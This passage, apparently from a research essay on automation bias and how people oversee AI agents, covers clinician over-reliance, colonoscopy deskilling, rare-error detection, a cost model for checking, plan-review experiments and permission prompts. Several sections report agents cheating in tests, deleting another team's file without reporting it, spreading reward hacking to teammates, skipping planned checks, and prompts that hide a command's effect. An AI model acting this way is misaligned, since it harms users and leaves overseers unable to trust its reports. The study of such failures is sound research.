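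A 2026 trial with a newer model found that doctors can resist more wrong advice than they normally do. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases, and the researchers had again inserted serious errors into three of its recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Both the rating and the colour were calculated from the judgements of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Both groups had training and faced the same errors, so at least part of the loss from wrong advice was avoidable. However, the ratings and colours came from AI, and would fail to warn doctors wherever the other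 models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

### Does regular use weaken unaided skill?

Clinicians need their own skill to recognise wrong advice. If regular use of a decision aid erodes that skill, they will become less able to catch the aid's errors, however hard they try.

The most prominent evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. One measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen and was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations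 without it.

The researchers compared these unaided examinations in the three months before and after the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. When the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period.

This observational study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies in the study had risen from 795 to 1,382, and suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues explain that the number rose because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which left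 the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been no busier overall, since other examinations replaced screening. But the patients from the waiting lists may have differed from earlier ones in ways the adjustment did not capture.

Detection with the AI switched on gives further reason for doubt, because at 25.3% in the second period it was also below the 28.4% that the same centres achieved before they had any AI. If clinicians had only lost unaided skill, the AI should have made up for at least some of the loss, and perhaps it did. But a change in the patients would also lower detection in both groups, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

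Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They might have paid less attention without it because they had grown used to its help, and that habit could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors with AI shift their effort from scanning for growths to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a source of hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

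Yuichi Mori also took part in a later test of the idea, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods.

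This trial also lacked a group that never used AI, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of detection to a 12% rise. A modest loss is possible, but a loss as large as the 31% in Poland is unlikely among these doctors.

The two studies may not contradict each other, because they measured different things. The Polish rate included adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one excluded growths smaller than 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not fall. The Polish doctors may therefore have overlooked mainly small growths, which the Norwegian trial would not have counted.

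## Why people stop checking, and which causes agents share

People miss errors for several reasons. One pilot may overlook a fault because he is talking to the controller, while another may look straight at the gauge and still see the normal reading he expected. Whether users of agents also over-rely depends on how many of these causes are present in their work.

### Attention moves to other tasks

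Other work can draw attention away from monitoring, as steering and managing fuel did in the simulator experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh.

Attention also drifts when nothing competes for it. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 60 people who searched 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on half the screens for some participants and on a tenth for others. After a quarter of the screens, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. The group with fewer Ts to find missed a larger share of them, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. The researchers recorded mind wandering but did not cause it, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment that varies the workload.

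Participants whose minds had wandered also took longer to decide that a screen contained no T. So the time a user spends on a page is poor evidence that she checked it.

People can over-rely on automation even without a heavy workload. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, medical students over-relied even when prescribing was their only task. The researchers note that the prevailing view in their field was that automation bias occurs only when people juggle several tasks.

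### Rare errors are harder to spot

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that experimenters have raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% just by making targets rarer.

Rarity has little effect on how well people can tell a target from its surroundings. It mainly makes them want more evidence before they call something a target. They may also give up sooner. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, participants dismissed screens without a T faster when Ts were rare.

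Professionals overlook rare targets too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists, airport security officers and drivers as examples. Higher stakes help only partly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when these earned a bigger reward than common ones, but when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

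A more reliable agent still leaves fewer unnoticed errors in total. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the user misses 10% of the errors, 50 go unnoticed. If only 10 are wrong and she misses 40%, four go unnoticed, but each error is four times as likely to be missed.

Most of these experiments used pictures that people could search in seconds. An agent's error may be a wrong assumption or a missing step, which users find more by reasoning than by looking, so the effect may differ in size for agents.

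### Repeated success builds trust

Experiments on feedback help explain why a long run of good results makes people less careful. When people search for rare targets and learn after each trial whether they were right, most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and face matching in which people missed more targets when targets were rare, but only if they received such feedback. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and still found more misses when targets were rare, so feedback cannot be the whole explanation.

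The feedback that an agent's user gets is also biased, because she counts a task as a success unless she learns of an error. The less she checks, the better the agent's record looks, which gives her a reason to check even less.

A run of correct results also justifies less confidence than people might think. Thirty in a row don't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%, because an agent that errs that often would still produce such a run about one time in 20. If the user notices only half of all errors, 30 apparent successes don't rule out an error rate of nearly 20%.

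High trust is not necessary, however, since Skitka's students over-relied on an aid whose reliability they underestimated.

### Checking costs effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) proposed that people weigh the benefit of engaging with a task against the effort it takes. In the paper's experiments, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Both the difficulty of the maze and the money at stake affected how often they accepted the AI's wrong answers, which suggests that over-reliance is partly a choice.

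People also start with the easiest check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts who checked data analyses produced by AI. They first looked at what the tool had done, and considered whether the result made sense only if something looked wrong. This order saves effort, but if the procedure looks normal, nothing prompts the analyst to question the result.

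How long it takes to check an AI's answer depends partly on things the user can't control. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that checking takes longer where internet connections are unreliable, local reference works are scarce and journals charge for access.

### A ready answer replaces the search for evidence

Most of the airline pilots who received a finished route did not look closely at the storm beside it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* links this kind of behaviour to anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Experimental evidence supports this explanation. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, over-reliance falls when people have to engage with a task before seeing the AI's answer, though this takes more effort.

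Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which participants opened all the information they needed to refute wrong advice but still followed it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". A user can therefore put all the time and effort of a check into reviewing an answer and gain nothing from it.

### When a check pays

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

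*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *e* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the detection rate (the share of errors the check catches), *L* is the loss the user avoids by catching an error, and *c* is the cost of the check. *L* depends on timing, because catching a wrong payment before it leaves the account usually saves more than catching it afterwards.

Suppose a bookkeeper uses an agent to pay suppliers, and her time costs £30 an hour. Comparing a payment with the invoice and the order takes her three minutes, which costs £1.50, and catches 80% of errors. The table shows how the rule applies to this full check and to a 12-second glance.

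| Check | Chance of error | Detection rate | Loss avoided | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check | 2% | 80% | £200 | £3.20 | £1.50 |
| Full check, better agent | 0.5% | 80% | £200 | £0.80 | £1.50 |
| Full check, better agent, large payments | 0.5% | 80% | £2,000 | £8.00 | £1.50 |
| Glance | 2% | 10% | £200 | £0.40 | £0.10 |

The full check is worth its cost when the agent is wrong 2% of the time, but with the better agent it is worth it only for large payments. For a £200 loss, the break-even error rate is *c* / (*d* × *L*) = 1.50 / 160, or just under 1%.

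The glance also leaves her better off, but by 30p per payment, compared with £1.70 for the full check. Someone who glances at everything may feel diligent while missing most of the benefit of checking.

The quantities in the rule affect one another. If rarer errors cause the bookkeeper's detection rate to fall from 80% to 60%, each check on the better agent saves 60p instead of 80p. Checks can also do harm, because people sometimes reject good work. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) notes that people often worsen a system's overall performance when they intervene to improve it. The cost of a check should include such mistakes.

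The rule compares checking with not checking, but a third option is not to delegate the task. That may be the better choice if the agent often makes mistakes and nobody can easily check its work.

### Reasonable sampling and over-reliance

If the bookkeeper stops checking small payments by the better agent, a few errors that she could have caught will get through. It is more useful to judge her policy than to call each of these errors over-reliance. She over-relies when she skips checks that would have been worth the effort.

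She should still check a sample. Checking 50 of every 1,000 small payments costs £75 and prevents about £40 of losses, so she pays about £35 for information about the agent. If the agent's error rate rose from 0.5% to 5%, she would have an 87% chance of finding at least one error in the sample, compared with 18% at the old rate. Without the sample, she might not learn of the change until a supplier complained.

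Whether her policy is reasonable depends on her estimate of the error rate. Suppose she believes the agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, but the true figure is 2%. Over 1,000 payments, she saves £1,500 of her time by not checking, but lets through 16 errors that full checks would have caught, at a cost of £3,200. Not checking would be reasonable if the error rate were 0.5%, but at 2% it is over-reliance. If the true rate is 0.5% and she checks everything because she overestimates it, she spends £1,500 of her time to prevent £800 of losses.

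Users can misjudge how much harm an agent's errors do as easily as how often it makes them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. A language model rated the harm in about 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor, and in 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. People are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures, so these shares do not describe agents in general, but they show how much the harm varies.

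Suppose negligible incidents cost nothing, minor ones £20, significant ones £500 and severe ones £20,000. The average loss is then about £770, with nearly nine-tenths of it coming from the rare severe cases. A user who has seen only typical failures would estimate the loss at about £20 and skip checks that were well worth making.

### Pilots, clinicians and agent users compared

All five causes can affect people who use agents, and several are likely to be stronger for them.

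| Cause | Pilots and clinicians | Users of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attention moves elsewhere | Monitoring is part of the job, although other duties compete with it | Many delegate a task so that they can do something else |
| Rare errors | Training can include failures that seldom occur at work | Most meet only the failures that happen to surface |
| Repeated success | The system does much the same job each time | The job can change with every request |
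| Cost of checking | They usually judge one recommendation at a time, with instruments, findings or reference works to hand | They may have to read a long record of actions or repeat the work |
| Ready answer | They can usually work out an answer themselves | They may be unable to do the task, and often read the agent's own account of the result |

The medical students in the prescribing experiment missed most of the dangers that their software failed to flag, even though they had training and a drug reference. An agent's user may have to judge much more material with much less help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a dense stream of reasoning, tool calls and results that an agent can produce faster than anyone can review it. Expertise in a related field does not always protect the user. The paper's example is an experienced software developer who uses an agent to write code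 in an unfamiliar programming language.

The lack of independent evidence is perhaps the most serious difference. A pilot can compare a fire warning with the engine's temperature gauge, but a user who reads only an agent's report relies on the system she is supposed to check. Agents can misstate what their tools returned, and their reports can hide failures.

In its cybersecurity tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules prohibited. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models did so in some runs. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models acknowledged less than half the time that the behaviour was wrong. Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is therefore an easy check, but it misses many violations.

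Agent users also have some advantages. Few of them have to decide within seconds, and many can pause a run, test the result or restore an earlier version of a file. Software developers are especially well placed to catch errors. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls software the exception among agents' tasks, because other programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. This also makes it easier to train agents to write software well. In law, by contrast, a qualified person has to assess the work and agents currently struggle more, so errors tend to be most common where they take the most work to find.

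### How often agents go wrong

To apply the rule, a user needs an error rate, but figures from late 2026 show that no single rate describes AI agents. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

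OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, so the developer's name does not reliably predict how often a model cheats. An agent that rarely cheats may still make many honest mistakes, which these figures do not cover.

A low average can hide a serious weakness. A rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios could mean that an agent cheats rarely in all of them, or that it cheats 20% of the time in one and never in the other 24. In the second case, the average would badly mislead someone whose work resembles that one scenario.

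Success also varies greatly between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between August and mid-October, coding agents working for the company's researchers succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that success fell as tasks got longer, from 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures do not show how often agents presented wrong work as finished, because an agent that did not succeed alone may have stopped or needed help.

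Suppose a researcher has given such an agent 90 monitoring tasks and ten coding tasks. At OpenAI's rates, it would complete about 74 of the 100. If she uses that overall record to decide how closely to check its next piece of code, she will expect it to fail about a quarter of the time, when the true rate for coding is three-quarters. She needs a separate record for each kind of task, but ten coding tasks are too few to estimate the coding rate precisely.

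Records also go out of date. The success rate on tasks of two to four hours was 23% in March, half the October figure, so a researcher who relied on her spring experience might check too much in the autumn. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

An agent's surroundings can change its error rate even when the model and the kind of task stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen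 an empty record. Testing an agent alone would therefore give a user a misleading estimate of how it would behave in a team.

Past success predicts future success best when the model, the task and the surroundings stay the same. These change less for a cockpit warning system than for a general-purpose agent, whose user may change all three in an afternoon.

### Predictions for agent users

If the causes found in cockpits and clinics also affect agent users, studies should find that:

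1. Users accept many wrong plans, actions and results even when the evidence against them is on the screen, and they miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.
2. Users who do other work while an agent runs catch fewer of its errors than users who only watch it.
3. Users catch more of the errors that they can see in the result than of those that they could find only by reconstructing what the agent did.
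4. Users who could do the task themselves catch more errors than those who could not, but still miss some.
5. After an agent succeeds at one kind of task, users check too little when they give it another kind that it does badly.

Other results would count against this comparison. If users check much more when the stakes rise or the task changes, they are roughly weighing the effort of checking against the harm a missed error could do, and are less complacent than the earlier research suggests. If people miss as many errors in work they believe a colleague did, the problem is with checking others' work in general, and agents add little to it.

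## Accepting an agent's plan

A user who spots a fault in an agent's plan can correct it before the agent acts. The currency example comes from an experiment that measured how often people trust a faulty plan and whether letting them edit it helps.

### An experiment with six everyday tasks

He and colleagues analysed the results of 248 people recruited online, each of whom used an agent for the same six tasks. The agent worked with simulated tools and wrote a plan of numbered steps for every task. Its plans for setting alarms, booking return flights and arranging a trip to Japan were good. The other three had faults:

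- **Currency exchange.** One main step contained both transactions, although the agent could take only one action per main step.
- **Credit card payment.** The user gave only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step for looking up the full number.
- **Television repair.** The last step, notifying the user, matched none of the agent's tools.

The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64. Two groups could edit the plan, and two had to accept it unchanged. In one group of each pair, the agent then ran by itself. In the other, it showed each action to the participant, who could approve it, comment on it or replace it. Participants earned a 5p bonus for every good plan and every correct result.

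Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and used the ratings to calculate a calibrated-trust score:

score = 1 if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated below 5; otherwise 0

A group's score is the average of these. Group scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 on the three imperfect plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 on the three good plans.

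Participants hardly distinguished good plans from imperfect ones. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, people trusted both kinds 87% of the time. The average score over all six tasks was about 0.50, which is what someone would get by trusting every plan.

### Repairing the currency plan

To fix the currency plan, a participant had to click "split step" beside the sale of dollars, which made the sale its own main step.

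None of the 127 people who had to accept the plan unchanged got both transactions done, whether or not they supervised the agent. Among the 121 who could edit the plan, 10% succeeded when the agent ran by itself and 13% when they supervised it, or about 14 people in total. Of the 121, 104 changed at least one of their six plans, so most of those who failed had used the editing tools. One participant who left most plans alone explained that "they looked fine".

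Only the rule from the tutorial gave people a reason to object to the plan, so the low success rate shows that they struggled to predict how the agent would carry it out, which is a different problem from not reading it. Users of real agents may find such predictions even harder, because few of them get a tutorial on how the agent works.

The missing sale was easier to notice during execution. In the two groups that could not edit, 11% and 20% distrusted the plan, but 48% and 44% distrusted the execution. Even so, more than half of each group trusted an execution that had left out one of the two transactions.

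### How editing made good plans worse

Editing lowered the average rating of the three good plans from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The harm was clearest in the alarm task. When the agent ran by itself, it set the alarms correctly for 95% of people who had left the plan alone but only 75% of those who could edit it.

Participants deleted steps more often than they added or split them, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. These deletions may have removed details that the agent needed. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and left participants less confident in the plan.

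Whether editing is worthwhile depends on how many plans are faulty. When participants also supervised the agent, those who could edit did about 9 percentage points better on faulty plans and 3 points worse on good ones. At those rates, editing increases the number of correct results only if more than about a quarter of plans are faulty. Most of the differences behind this estimate could be due to chance. When the agent ran by itself, people who could edit did worse on average even with faulty plans, because they gained less on the currency task than they lost on the other two.

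### Was trust in the plans misplaced?

He and colleagues concluded that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Their score is a weak test of this because it compares trust with the plan's rating, but participants were asked about the outcome. The table compares trust, calculated from the published scores, with actual outcomes in the group that neither edited nor supervised.

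| Task | Plan rating | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trusting the credit card plan was usually harmless. The researchers wrote that the agent could not complete the task correctly without looking up the card number, yet by their own measure it completed the task correctly in 78% of runs. A participant who expected the agent to succeed was probably right, but the researchers counted her trust as an error.

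The trip to Japan shows the opposite problem. The plan was good, so people scored well for trusting it, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Nobody could have found that mistake by reading the plan. Supervising the agent helped more, raising the success rate from 6% to 23%.

Participants were still too trusting overall. They trusted 87% of the plans, and only 54% of the runs succeeded. But judging the plans better could have prevented only some of the failures. Across all four groups, runs based on top-rated plans succeeded about 67% of the time, compared with 59% for plans rated 3 or 4. When a run failed despite a good plan, it was nearly always because the agent filled in the wrong details for an action or could not produce a valid one.

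### Reading the plan instead of the work

A plan can also affect how closely people check the work that follows. Five of the 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and judged the finished work partly by how good the plan looked. One said he corrected anything he disliked in the plan and added, "I don't care what it does in between". Another had reorganised his work around detailed specifications because he could not check every step and still move fast.

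Reviewing an agent's plan instead of its code saves effort, since the plan is much shorter. This is safe only if the developer has read the plan properly and the agent has followed it.

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT* and found that six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or accepted them with little review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One read no more than a page before accepting, and later lost half an hour during deployment to a problem covered in a section he had skipped.

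Another interviewee did the reverse, barely reviewing the finished code because he had already seen it in the plan. Each habit can be reasonable by itself. A developer who skims the plan can still catch errors in the code, and one who studies the plan may know which parts of the code to inspect. But a developer who skims the plan because she expects to check the code, then skips the code because she has seen the plan, hasn't checked either one carefully.

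### Waypoint, a system for reviewing plans

Felder and colleagues used the interviews to design Waypoint, an extension for a code editor. An agent normally presents its plan as a long message in a chat. Waypoint turns the plan into a document that separates what the developer needs to judge from the details the agent needs to do the work. The document shows:

- what the work will and will not include, and which sources the agent could not reach;
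- the agent's assumptions, marked according to whether they rest on the existing code, an outside source, a test still to come or nothing at all;
- important decisions, with the alternatives the agent rejected;
- criteria for each phase, marked as ones the agent can test or ones that need a person's judgement.

The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a criterion, and then send the plan back for revision. The agent starts work only when she clicks "Accept plan".

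In the test, 16 developers each planned two features, a recoverable trash folder and custom list ordering, for a bookmark manager they had never worked on. They planned one feature with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of a coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex.

Developers took an average of 18.0 minutes to review and revise a plan with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary plan mode. Their comments and instructions contained 83 separate points with Waypoint and 54 without it. With Waypoint, they also made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with 6, and corrected or added to what the software should do 15 times, compared with 7. With the ordinary plan mode, they spent more of their effort on how the plan was laid out.

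They were also more willing to let the agent proceed, giving an average rating of 3.9 out of 5 with Waypoint and 3.4 without. They did not score significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan, but the quiz had only three questions and could easily have missed a modest improvement. The researchers planted no faults in the plans, so the test cannot show whether Waypoint helps people catch errors or whether their greater willingness to proceed was justified.

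*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. People who used an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

### Revising a plan can raise trust

Helping to revise a plan may make it seem better than it is. For *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the plans, and half of them were wrong. In one version of the task, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and the model rewrote everything from that line onwards.

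Average trust rose from 4.12 to 4.45 on a seven-point scale after the model rewrote its own plan, although the new version could still be wrong. Participants correctly accepted or rejected 69% of the rewritten plans, compared with 76% of plans they had no chance to revise. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the planner would correct itself and so read the revised plan less critically.

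Trust in the rewritten plans was also higher than the 3.85 rating for the version without revision. That comparison is less fair, because participants gave the 3.85 rating just after learning whether the plan was right, while those who revised a plan were not told.

The same study found that explanations raised accuracy to 88% without increasing trust. But before participants decided whether to accept a plan, they read an explanation that stated whether the plan was right. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that explanations help people find faults themselves.

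### Do stronger agents keep to their plans?

He and colleagues built their agent on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Current agents can take many actions to complete one step, so they are unlikely to lose half a currency order for the same reason. They still depart from their plans in other ways.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which an agent built on one of four newer models tried to fix real software bugs. The standard plan given to the agent was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduced the bug, fix the bug and then test the fix. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduced the bug. DeepSeek-V3 often left out steps or took them in the wrong order, while Devstral-small followed the order but added steps. On a harder set of bugs, the agents' score for following the plan fell by an average of 13%.

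The agents fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with no plan, and repeating the plan every five steps made them follow it more closely and improved their results. They did worse with a poor plan than with none. Adding sensible steps could also worsen results when the steps did not fit how a model usually worked, which may be another reason why a user's improvements to a plan can backfire. Liu and colleagues used general instructions that came with the agent, so their results may not apply to plans that an agent writes for one task and a user approves.

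To test that situation, Felder and colleagues had agents running Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 carry out all 32 plans that the developers had accepted. Every result passed the researchers' tests of the requested features. So did 16 runs without a plan, which suggests that these agents could handle the main task without one.

The agents were less reliable at carrying out requests that the developers had added during review. Of the 51 such requests that the researchers traced into the accepted plans, the agents carried out 42: 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan mode. Waypoint also instructed the agent to record evidence as it worked, so those instructions may explain its higher rate as much as the review does. The extra work lengthened the average run, which took 21.7 minutes with Waypoint and 15.0 without.

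In the ordinary plan mode, agents neglected seven requests, six of which concerned tests, a final check or delivering the work in stages. One developer had asked the agent to compare its finished work with every requirement. The accepted plan included this comparison, but the agent never made it. In another run, the agent stopped after the server side of the feature and didn't make the planned web and mobile changes.

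A strong agent can get the main function right and still skip the checks in its plan. Developers who treat the plan as a record of the work are particularly at risk, because they may believe the agent ran those checks.

### The case for reviewing plans

Plan review happens before the agent has spent money, changed files or contacted anyone, so mistakes are still easy to correct. It is also short. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees recalled that working without a plan had left him with "a huge changeset that I cannot review". Because plan review takes little time and can prevent a large loss, it may be worthwhile even if it catches only a small share of errors.

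Users rejected 39% of plans in figures that the next section examines, but the rate varies between systems. Felder and colleagues cite an earlier tool whose users approved 82% of its coding plans. Users may reject a sound plan because they want something different or dislike how it is written, so neither figure measures how many faults they caught.

Reviewing a plan also gives users a chance to tell the agent things it could not know. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study questioned the agent's choices, named the approach they wanted and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves. They broke large tasks into small ones so they could test each part separately. One had learned that an agent without guidance made inconsistent technical decisions in different parts of a project. In the Waypoint test, a developer decided that deleted bookmarks should stay in the trash for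 30 days and that users should see how many days remained, and the agent built both features.

People can make such corrections well because they know best what they want. They are less likely to notice the agent's unstated assumptions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether a question could draw people's attention to such assumptions. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

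Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to choose a step and name an assumption behind it. Others had to imagine what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Naming an assumption reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental load, although participants thought imagining a change or failure was more helpful. Participants could see the finished draft as well as the plan, so naming an assumption might work less well when people have only a plan to judge.

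Even when a plan states a false assumption, the reviewer has to know it is false to catch it. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees described a plan that relied on a connection the company's network did not allow. The restriction was recorded deep in another team's wiki, and the agent had not taken it into account. A reviewer who had never seen that page could have read the plan several times without noticing the problem.

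## Approving an agent's steps one by one

After a user accepts a plan, many agents still show permission prompts before certain actions. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, most of them probably for harmless actions.

### What a prompt shows

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some approval prompts show only "Allow this action?", while others also explain the risk. Most print the raw command on a single line.

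A user who is asked to approve a command has to work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which a user had asked to replace one word in a file. The prompt contained a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, replaced the word and searched for both the old word and the new one. The script's only effect was to change one word, but this was not stated in the prompt. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code setup.py contains, so a user who approves it without opening the file does not know what she has allowed.

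A clear approval prompt can still leave out the fact the user needs to judge the step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so to object, the user has to know what went into the file several steps earlier.

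In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests for approval, half of which were unsafe because they broke the user's instructions. When the prompt gave only a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the safe ones. Adding exact details cut unsafe approvals to 43.3%, and adding the original instructions and a log of earlier steps cut them to 32.5%. Approvals of safe requests fell only to 87.5%, but the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 39. Only 20 people used each version of the prompt, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Poor prompts seem to explain some of the wrong approvals, but people who had all the evidence still approved about a third of the unsafe requests.

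Zhong and colleagues also analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved approval prompts that did not reveal a command's effect, with some reports in both groups. These counts cannot show whether letting an agent act without asking is riskier than approving its steps, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ran without trouble.

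### Rules and settings that replace the prompt

Users can avoid prompts by giving standing permission. Many prompts offer an answer such as "don't ask again" for one type of command, and a user can also write a rule in a settings file. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, she can choose a mode for the whole session. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes these four among others:

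- **Manual.** The agent reads files without asking, but needs permission for most edits and commands.
- **Accept edits.** The agent can also change files and run common file commands without asking.
- **Auto.** The agent stops asking about each action, and an automatic check blocks the ones it classes as dangerous.
- **Bypass permissions.** The agent acts without prompts or the automatic check, apart from a few exceptions.

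Auto and bypass are both forms of auto-approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some commands. Many of these rules covered every command starting with a word such as "python", which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found the same "python" rule among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. One person's settings allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks off.

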